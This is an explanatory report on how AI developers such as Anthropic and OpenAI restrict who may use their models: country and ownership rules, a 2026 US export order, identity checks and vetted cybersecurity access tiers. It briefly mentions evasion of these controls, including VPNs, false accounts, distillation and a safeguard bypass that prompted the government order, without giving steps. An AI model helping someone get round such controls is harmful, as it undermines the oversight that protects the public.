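# Whom AI companies sell to: customer restrictions, usage policies and their enforcement as safety measures

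## How an AI company controls who may use its models

Companies that develop large AI models refuse service in some countries and to some companies, ask some users to prove who they are, and forbid certain uses in the terms that every customer accepts. A *customer restriction* is a rule that refuses or limits service because of who the customer is. A *usage policy*, also called an acceptable use policy, is the part of a developer's terms that lists which uses are forbidden and which are allowed only under certain conditions. Developers also build *technical safeguards* into the models and the systems around them. These include training a model to refuse some requests and running *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that inspect requests or outputs and block or flag those they classify as harmful.

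Most of the public detail comes from two American developers, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it). Their terms and help pages are good evidence of what the rules are, but much weaker evidence of how the rules work in practice. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found that companies rarely disclose how they enforce them.

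### The routes by which a model reaches its users

Most people know AI models through consumer apps. The developer runs the model on servers it controls and gives each user an account, which it can limit or close. It can also ask for proof of identity. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the policy in force from 8 July 2026 lets Anthropic request a scan of a passport or driving licence, along with a selfie. A company spokesperson said this applied to a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned.

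Businesses more often use an *application programming interface*, or API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the developer's servers and receive the model's answers. If a bank builds a chatbot this way, the developer's customer is the bank. The person typing is the bank's customer, and the developer may not know who that person is. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled form of the username that stays the same for the same person without revealing a name.

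A customer's data settings determine what the developer can read on the API. By default, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer when needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. Some customers are approved for *zero data retention*, under which OpenAI stores none of their content after processing a request, except images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious misuse is visible only across several requests, for example when someone probes the safeguards repeatedly or spreads a project over many accounts. A system that checks each request separately and then deletes it will miss such misuse.

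Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition for business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI instead built what it calls Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The content stays either in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert, but not the text behind it unless the customer chooses to share it.

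Customers can also buy the same models from a cloud provider, in which case the developer sees much less of how they are used. Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells Claude, GPT and other models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts run by its own team, and the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. AWS enforces the rules itself. Under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its employees may review whatever the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, it stores only the flagged traffic and checks it automatically. AWS may suspend customers who break the rules or ignore its questions.

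A developer keeps some leverage over resellers because it can set conditions before it lets them offer a model. AWS's *Data retention* describes human review of Fable traffic as one such condition, so a customer who insists on zero retention cannot call the model unless AWS and Anthropic agree on an exemption. The older Claude Opus 4.8 has no such condition, and AWS retains nothing from it. How closely a customer is monitored also depends partly on the reseller. By July 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, had let some eligible customers apply for modified monitoring, and warned that detection may be less accurate when no human reviews the traffic.

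Large customers may negotiate their own contracts. According to TechTarget's *Business vs. provider*, a provider can change a policy whenever it likes, whereas both sides must agree to change a contract. The two sides can also negotiate what the developer may see and when it may cut the customer off. Outsiders usually cannot read these contracts. Klyman found that developers' contracts with resellers often include use restrictions, but could not establish how far those contracts alter the public policies. A contract also does not necessarily give a customer access to everything a developer offers. OpenAI tells applicants to Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work, that a purchase alone does not guarantee access.

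On the last route the developer hands over the model itself. A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that training produced, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights people can download and run without the developer's servers. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey, 12 released the weights of their main model openly as of April 2024. Some arrangements fall in between. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, did not publish its weights but supplied them to customers to run on their own premises. When people run a model on their own computers, the developer cannot read logs of their use or cut off their access by closing an account. It still has the licence, a legal text that restricts how the model may be used. Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model covered more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where people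 share models, which suggests how many copies a developer would have to track. Any refusals that the developer trained into the model come with the weights, but the classifiers on its servers do not.

### Where, who, what for, and what this request asks

Before a model answers a request, its developer can consider the customer's location, identity and intended use, as well as the content of the request.

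A developer can restrict access by location, offering its service only in certain countries and territories, called *supported regions*. But a company based elsewhere can set up a subsidiary in a supported region. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore bars any business more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the business operates. To apply this *ownership rule*, Anthropic needs to know who the customer is as well as where it is.

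In *know-your-customer checks*, a company verifies a customer's identity, and sometimes their purpose, before or during service. Banks have done this for decades. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, a sceptical essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the American Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report currency transactions above $10,000. The essay accepts that such checks may make sense in narrow cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems. It objects to wider use because the bank rule has a clear threshold, whereas there is no agreed way to separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work.

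Usage policies address what customers use a model for. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 developers, some on kinds of content (harassment, malware) and some on whole fields of use. How far these policies bind anyone is a legal question. In practice, a developer usually learns a customer's purpose from the customer, who may lie about it.

A company's sales policy sets who may use its models, mostly at the level of an account, through documents and declarations. Technical safeguards have to screen what each request asks for, within moments, from the text available to them. Klyman similarly distinguishes acceptable use policies, which govern users, from *model behaviour policies*, which govern what the model does. The same ban can appear in both. For example, a developer can forbid malware in its terms and also train the model to refuse to write it. People get around the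 terms by lying or by ignoring them, and around the safeguards with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Honest and dishonest people often make the same requests, so a company cannot reliably tell them apart by the text alone. For example, an attacker and a security tester hired by a system's owner may both ask for code that exploits a certain flaw. Developers have therefore begun to base the strictness of their safeguards on what they know about the customer. *Vetted access* means releasing a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to customers who have passed a check.

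### One customer, from sign-up to a blocked request

A hypothetical twelve-person firm does penetration testing, which means it breaks into other companies' systems with permission and reports what it finds. The firm is two years old, owned by its founders and based in a supported region, so its location and ownership cause no problems. It opens an API account with Anthropic, accepts the usage policy and enters its billing details.

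Claude helps a security firm review code and fix known flaws. But when an employee asks for a working exploit, to prove to a client that an attacker could use a weakness the firm has found, a classifier blocks the request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets an administrator apply for access for the whole firm by giving its legal name, address and registration number, proof of the administrator's identity, and a description of the work. For offensive testing, a small firm without an industry accreditation must further show that it has been registered for at least a year, point to public information about its services, name at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past twelve months. It must also attest to its own security, including background checks on staff, and let Anthropic retain its data.

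An applicant with good papers may still not get access. In an earlier version of the same guidance, also from October 2026, Anthropic listed the considerations that can count against an applicant. One was whom the work is ultimately for, as the company takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Another was whether the legal environment could allow someone to compel the applicant to hand over its access. If our firm's biggest client were a police force, it might wait a long time or be refused.

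Anthropic aims to decide on the firm's application within two weeks, though it admits that demand has slowed reviews. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, but almost everything the firm sells is work on other people's systems. For client work, the firm must apply again, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Client work is usually done as a "managed service", in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that they have reviewed. An administrator must then switch on access for named members of the testing team, up to 75 people. If the firm exceeds that limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within it.

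If the firm had bought Claude through Bedrock, it would probably not have got past the application stage. Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers with an exemption from data retention. It says this is because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. But AWS says its own staff review flagged Fable traffic, so the limitation presumably concerns other models or who does the reviewing.

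Some months later a client asks whether its website would survive a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with traffic until it stops responding, and gives written permission for a test. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks at every level of the programme, so the firm should expect to be blocked despite the client's permission. It should also expect some blocks on permitted work, since Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers still sometimes block such work by mistake. The ordinary safeguards still apply to the firm's requests about biology.

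OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a different kind of block, in which a customer's software receives an error with the code "cyber_policy". Customers with zero data retention can get this error after a single suspicious request. For other customers, the error means that their traffic has crossed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn the model. If the firm has attached safety identifiers to its requests, OpenAI can suspend one user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, all twelve people at the firm may lose access, and they can write to support if they cannot wait out the seven days.

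### What a sales policy could achieve

Customer restrictions and usage policies might make the world safer in at least three ways, which company statements tend not to distinguish.

The most ambitious aim of a customer restriction is to *deny a capability*. Anthropic defended its ownership rule largely on these grounds, arguing that subsidiaries of Chinese companies could use Claude to build applications that end up serving military and intelligence services, or to improve rival models through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For this to work, the refused customer must go without the capability, get a worse version of it, or get it noticeably later. The relevant evidence is therefore about evasion and *substitution*, which means a refused customer's switch to another supplier or model that serves the same purpose. If an open-weight model does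 the job nearly as well, the rule denies very little, even with perfect enforcement.

A more modest aim is to make misuse take more effort and be easier to trace. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company collects extra identification and professional information from applicants, but that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Imperfect checks can still be worthwhile if some attackers give up at the form and others leave a name that investigators can trace. Showing that they are worthwhile would require data on how many attackers the checks delayed or exposed, how many got through on stolen or borrowed identities, and what happened to those who were caught. The Cato Institute's essay rightly stresses the last point, since tracing attackers protects nobody if no enforcement follows. The assessment should also include the delays our testing firm faced,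 because they burden the defenders the programme is meant to help.

The remaining aim is *non-participation*, which means that the company does not want to take part in a harm, even if others do. This aim does not fail when a refused customer goes to a competitor, just as a doctor who refuses to attend an execution has not failed because another doctor agrees to. The customer's move would be a failure if the aim were to deny them the technology. Evidence that the company takes part anyway, through a reseller it does not supervise or an exception in a contract, would count against it. The refusal might also make people safer if it slows the project down or other suppliers follow. If neither happens, the company may still have a good moral reason for its rule, but it should not count the rule as a safety measure.

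## Restrictions by country, ownership and nationality

A company that wants to keep its models away from a hostile state has to decide which customers count as foreign. Location is the easiest to check. Ownership is harder, since a Chinese group can own a Singaporean company whose paperwork looks local. The user's nationality is harder still, but the US government required Anthropic to use it as the test for eighteen days in June 2026.

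### Location

Companies that publish a list of supported regions exclude every country not on it. Anthropic attributes its exclusions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks", which could cover both military use by an adversary and local laws that are hard to comply with, so an unsupported country is not necessarily considered hostile.

Developers have to infer where a customer is, usually from the network address a request comes from, which databases match to a country. A virtual private network, or VPN, defeats this by relaying traffic through a computer somewhere else, so that a user in Shanghai appears to be in Tokyo. A developer can also text a code to a phone number or check which country's bank issued the payment card. Both are harder to fake, but they show where somebody opened an account, which may not be where they are now. A Chinese student in London could fail such a check,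 while an engineer in Shenzhen with a foreign card could pass. On the API, the network address is even weaker evidence of a user's location, because it belongs to the customer's server. If a Singaporean firm runs an app with users in China, all its requests arrive from Singapore.

China was already missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries, but OpenAI did not begin to enforce that restriction until July 2024. In June, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools* relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had warned developers in China that it would start blocking their access the following month. Until then, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, developers there had used the API to get access, although Beijing blocked the ChatGPT app. No government had required OpenAI to act, and GZERO guessed that the move was precautionary. Chinese AI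 companies immediately began trying to recruit the affected developers as customers.

Two years later OpenAI still did not allow direct access from China, but RTÉ reported in September 2025 that users there were reaching ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs. A Chinese company with an office in Singapore doesn't need a VPN, because a location rule doesn't restrict access based on who owns the office.

### Ownership

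Anthropic's ownership rule, which took effect on 4 September 2025, addresses this gap. Anthropic's main argument is that companies controlled by authoritarian states face laws that can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they find these demands hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. If that is right, moving an office to Singapore does very little to reduce the risk. Anthropic also wrote that it did not want its models to help such companies compete globally with American and allied ones, which is more a commercial and geopolitical reason than a safety one.

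The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* called it the first such change by a major US AI company and gave an estimate of lost global revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimate dates from the week of the announcement, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to give up than of what it eventually lost. An Anthropic executive conceded that some of the business would go to competitors, which could weaken a rule meant to deny a capability.

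The ban also covers organisations that use Claude through a cloud service. Anthropic depends on its resellers to enforce it there, and AWS presumably has most of the responsibility for finding out who owns a Bedrock customer.

#### Counting to 50 per cent

The words "directly or indirectly" leave it unclear how to calculate ownership through a chain of companies. Suppose P, a parent company headquartered in an unsupported region, owns 60 per cent of B, a holding company in Singapore, and B owns 60 per cent of C, a software firm in Dublin. Does P own more than half of C?

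Multiplying the stakes gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so P has a claim on 36 per cent of C's profits, and by that measure C may use Claude. But P can outvote everyone else at B, and B can outvote everyone else at C, so P can usually decide what C does. If the rule follows the chain of control, C is banned.

Anthropic's announcement gives no method for counting ownership. The 50 per cent test is one instance of a broader clause, which covers any organisation whose ownership structure subjects it to control from an unsupported region. That clause supports following the chain of control, and so does the reason for the rule. A government that wants to pressure C through P needs P's votes, and P's share of the dividends does not matter.

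American sanctions law offers a more developed model. The Treasury's sanctions office keeps a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* summarises the office's "50 percent rule", which applies the same treatment to any entity that is at least 50 per cent owned by listed persons, directly or indirectly, alone or together. In September 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a similar test for exports, known as the affiliates rule. It applies to parties on the department's Entity List, to which exporters need a licence to send many American goods, and to some parties on related lists.

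National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the affiliates rule adds listed owners' stakes together, so two listed owners with 30 and 20 per cent reach the threshold. The rule also applies through intermediate companies. If a company on the Entity List owns at least half of a non-US company, which in turn owns at least half of another non-US company, the rule covers both. In a chain of five 60 per cent stakes, the listed company's economic share of the last company is below 8 per cent (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078), but the rule still covers that company if it is outside the United States.

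Following the chain can also miss ownership that multiplication would catch. Suppose P owns 49 per cent of C directly and 49 per cent of B, and B owns the other 51 per cent of C. P's economic share of C is 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51, or about 74 per cent. But P's stake in B is too small for B to count as P's company, so B's holding is left out of the sum and P's counted share of C is only 49 per cent. Anyone designing a rule that is hard to avoid by rearranging ownership would want to use both calculations and also ask about board seats and voting agreements.

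The affiliates rule considers only ownership, whereas Anthropic's control clause could also cover a firm in which a Chinese shareholder has 30 per cent and appoints most of the board. Anthropic's percentage test is slightly looser than the affiliates rule. It requires ownership of "more than 50 per cent" rather than "50 per cent or more", so an equal joint venture meets only the affiliates rule's threshold. Anthropic's test also counts only shares held by companies. A Singaporean start-up wholly owned by its founders, all Chinese citizens, would therefore pass, and it is unclear whether the control clause would cover it.

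The biggest difference is that the American rules start from named parties, so an exporter can check a customer's owners against a list. Anthropic's rule starts from every company headquartered in an unsupported region, so it covers many more customers, and there is no list to check them against.

When a customer's ownership is not fully known, the affiliates rule puts the risk on the exporter. An exporter who knows that a listed party has a stake, but cannot establish how large it is, must apply for a licence. Anthropic announced no equivalent default. One would be hard to apply to API accounts opened with a credit card, because checking a chain of shareholders takes far longer than signing up.

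Anthropic's private rule is in force, but the government's affiliates rule is suspended for now. BIS suspended it in November 2025 for a year, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS has since added two months. The suspension is part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The rule remains in the regulations, and BIS can reinstate it. Baker McKenzie points out that it would be stricter than the sanctions rule in one respect, because a company with several listed owners would face the terms that apply to the most restricted owner.

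#### Whether competitors followed

OpenAI and Google had not adopted an ownership rule ten months after Anthropic did. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names companies that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal, and the affiliates rule would not have made them illegal on the basis of the 1260H listing alone, because it uses different lists.

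OpenAI defends the practice. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that OpenAI lets "certain companies" with Chinese owners use its models in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. *오픈AI·구글, '美 블랙리스트' 중국 기업에 AI 모델 제공*, a Korean-language account of the same story by 김, adds OpenAI's view that a company's nationality should not by itself decide access. Google sells in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, though it admits that sophisticated actors can get around geographical limits.

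There is some evidence on how OpenAI's approach works, and it supports both sides. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after its monitoring detected suspected distillation, and it reported the matter to the US government. Knowing who its users were presumably helped OpenAI, whereas Anthropic, which bans Alibaba, says that Alibaba reached Claude through false accounts. But OpenAI acted after the suspected copying had begun, and model outputs cannot be recalled. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, told the Financial Times that companies based in China should not get the most advanced models at all, whichever country they connect from.

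Anthropic's ownership rule applies to Claude when Microsoft resells it. It is less clear whether Microsoft applies its own ownership test to the OpenAI models on Azure, which the reporting on Singapore did not cover.

### Nationality

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. They share one underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody that evening.

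Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The letter imposed an *export control*, a government rule on which foreign persons or places may receive a technology. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model.

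#### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Checking location would not have helped, because it would have let in a French engineer in Boston, whom the order excluded, and blocked an American in Paris, whom it did not exclude.

Business accounts made the problem worse. Suppose the twelve-person testing firm from the previous section used Fable 5 to draft its reports, and two of its testers were Canadian. Anthropic would see one customer with an American address and could not tell which requests came from the Canadians. Safety identifiers would not reveal citizenship either. Greenberg Traurig adds that the order could reach people who never log in to Claude, if a company's internal tool or autonomous agent passes their requests to the model.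 American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Firms that ship machine tools or chip designs can manage this by checking a limited number of employees, whereas Anthropic described Fable as a commercial product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

It was also unclear whom the restriction covered. Anthropic referred to foreign nationals, whereas Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, refers to foreign persons. The export regulations exclude permanent residents from that term. On that reading, a passport would not show who could use the model, because permanent residents hold foreign passports.

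A total shutdown was therefore probably the only sure way to comply that evening. It may also have been close to what officials wanted, since Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reports that the government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The article also describes automated work stopping halfway through and businesses switching to rival models, some of them Chinese.

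#### Partial clearance and lifting

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners". These were over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had been able to use Mythos earlier in the month. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, the version for the general public.

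Mayer Brown notes that the second letter exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic from the licence requirement for Mythos. For these organisations, the government replaced the nationality test with one based on employer, which Anthropic could check. A Canadian could use the model if they worked at an approved company, even though an American at an unapproved one could not.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a classifier against the bypass that prompted the order. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

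#### The government's reasons and its legal footing

The government cited national security. Officials feared that hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics, and said the only evidence it had received was verbal and concerned a narrow bypass. Lutnick publicly explained his decision to lift the controls by saying that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

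Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a specific company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that there is some factual basis in the public record for the second concern, given the models' reported capabilities. It says that requiring a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose, is unprecedented.

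That criticism seems right, and it applies to the policy as much as to the law. If the danger is Chinese or Russian military intelligence, nationality is a poor proxy for it. The order excluded a British hospital's security team and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, but it would not have excluded an American criminal. The best defence of the order is speed, because a letter to one company can go out in an afternoon, whereas a rule that names end users and capabilities takes months to write. Mayer Brown makes a similar point, noting that the letters do not prevent more tailored controls later.

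Commerce may not have had the authority to issue the order. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, is not an export, and industry has relied on those opinions since. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

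#### The charge of ad hoc policy

Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard. It also warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, new releases would halt across the industry. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is more sceptical of intervention in general but similarly calls for a predictable process in place of "ad hoc decisions". Both critics have an interest in the dispute. Anthropic was the order's target, and the article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass.

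Still, the events support them. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between government and developers on new models, and the letter came before that framework had taken shape. In the same month, OpenAI received a request rather than a licence requirement. Wingrove and Metz report that, following this request from the administration, it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. When Mythos returned, Wingrove and Metz could not establish what the government had required of Anthropic. Another developer could have learned from these events that officials cared about bypasses, but not how serious a bypass has to be before they act, or what ends a suspension. According to Capacity, Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed for a codified process afterwards.

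#### The identity-document clause

PPC Land reports that Anthropic published its new privacy policy, which includes identity checks, on 8 June, four days before the government's letter. The dates do not support the connection some users made between the checks and the order while the models were offline. Gizmodo and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* both reported a denial by Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar, who said that the checks were "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout".

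The clause would not have solved the problem anyway. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to consumer accounts, so they do not apply to the business plans or the API. A driving licence also generally proves who somebody is but not their citizenship. To comply with another order like June's, a developer would need to collect proof of citizenship or residence status from every user and get its business customers to do the same for their staff. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, that would mean gathering an enormous amount of sensitive data to exclude people most of whom pose no risk.

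### The rule of November 2026

The next major federal rule in this area did not address nationality. In November 2026 BIS issued controls on remote access to advanced AI chips, effective from 19 November according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to or for companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule controls hardware and removes an existing control on the weights of advanced models, which was part of a Biden-era regulation that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

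The chip licence requirement affects sales of models through its use of the word "for". According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads "for" to include a data centre whose customer, from a country outside that group, is "providing SI models" to a company inside it (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI). If a developer rents a large foreign data centre and serves a Chinese company from it, the chip supplier may therefore need a licence, though the developer does not need one to answer the company's requests. How much this will restrict sales like those in Singapore depends on where developers run their models and how much capacity those customers use.

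The rule's ownership test differs from all the others. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it covers subsidiaries anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. The Dublin firm C, with its 36 per cent, would probably count as P's subsidiary. If a data centre cannot or will not supply information about its customers' owners, the rule presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use, which gives suppliers a strong reason to insist on getting that information.

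The dispute over BIS's authority also continues. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export regulations, and that it had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

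## Identity checks and vetted access

Vetting lets a developer assess customers individually, rather than in large groups defined by location, ownership or nationality. The developer can then sell a capability to a hospital's security team and refuse it to an anonymous account in the same city. OpenAI reviewed its API customers case by case in 2020, stopped as the business grew, and has since resumed the practice for its most dangerous capabilities.

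### The GPT-3 application reviews

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 so that outside developers could use GPT-3, then its largest language model. Developers joined a waiting list, and anyone who built an application on GPT-3 needed OpenAI's approval before offering it to the public. The review was mostly about the product and how people might abuse it.

In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, saying that better safeguards had made this possible. A year later it also stopped asking developers to register their applications, and said it would instead monitor for violations both automatically and manually. This made commercial sense, because somebody has to read every application, whereas a filter costs little per extra customer. It was also defensible on safety grounds, because a review before launch covers only a developer's plans, which may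 change, and GPT-3 was too weak to help much with anything worse than spam and misleading text.

OpenAI began to check identities again in April 2025. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* describes a rule requiring organisations to verify their identity before using the newest models, probably with a developer's government photo ID from a permitted country. Forrester expected OpenAI to tie each developer to one organisation, which would make it harder for one person to open accounts under several company names. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew (2025) that the check was simple but verified the organisation, not its individual users. One employee's ID could therefore give everyone on the company's account access to the models.

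### The steps of a check

Suppose a freelance researcher makes a living finding software flaws and reporting them for rewards. She wants fewer refusals from AI models, so she applies to OpenAI's Daybreak programme and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

Before an applicant can begin the identity check, OpenAI requires a paid plan, the Advanced Account Security setting and at least one physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the identity check ties a real person to the account and the key protects later logins. Without the key, a criminal could skip the vetting by stealing the password of someone who had passed it.

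Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, an identity-verification firm, to check who their users are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical identity document and rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences. Users may also have to take a live selfie. OpenAI considers further signals, such as the health of the user's device.

If she applied on behalf of an employer, she would also have to show that the employer exists and does security work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence has to match the applicant's.

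No document can prove a customer's stated purpose, but companies can attach consequences to lying about it. OpenAI's contract with enterprise customers includes the answers from their application forms, so a false answer may put a customer in breach before it sends any requests.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was approved under the programme's earlier version three hours after a block. Even after approval, software that calls OpenAI's API gets the standard safeguards unless it selects the Daybreak setting in each request.

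Monitoring and some blocks continue after approval. Fintable (2026) reproduces an email in which Anthropic tells an applicant that ransomware development stays blocked whatever their status and offers a form for reporting blocks that look like mistakes.

OpenAI can also withdraw our researcher's approval if she turns off the security setting or removes her only key. Even if she puts the key back, she has to verify her identity again, and OpenAI may refuse her. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also limits how long a stolen credential is useful by requiring customers on the lowest tier to replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, those customers may not use API keys at all.

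### Glasswing, the verification programmes and Daybreak

Anthropic chose the participants in its first programme for its strongest cybersecurity model rather than taking open applications. Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, gave them access to the model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic named its launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

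The Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing and reduced the safeguards on less capable Claude models for security teams that applied. In October, Anthropic merged the two into a single programme with three tiers, and Glasswing members moved into the top tier (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, started with individuals instead. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for customers willing to prove more about their work. OpenAI announced that it also gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the American and British government institutes that test AI models, so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

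| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
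| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Customers with a separate approval | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, and the GPT-5.6 Cyber model |

OpenAI requires more vetting for stronger models. Approved Blue customers face the same safeguards as the general public when they use GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI says it is working on changing this and meanwhile directs them to the Sol and Luna models. Even Red approval does not cover GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs its own approval. OpenAI accepts requests to the model only from network addresses on an agreed list, so a thief with a stolen key would also have to send requests from inside the customer's network.

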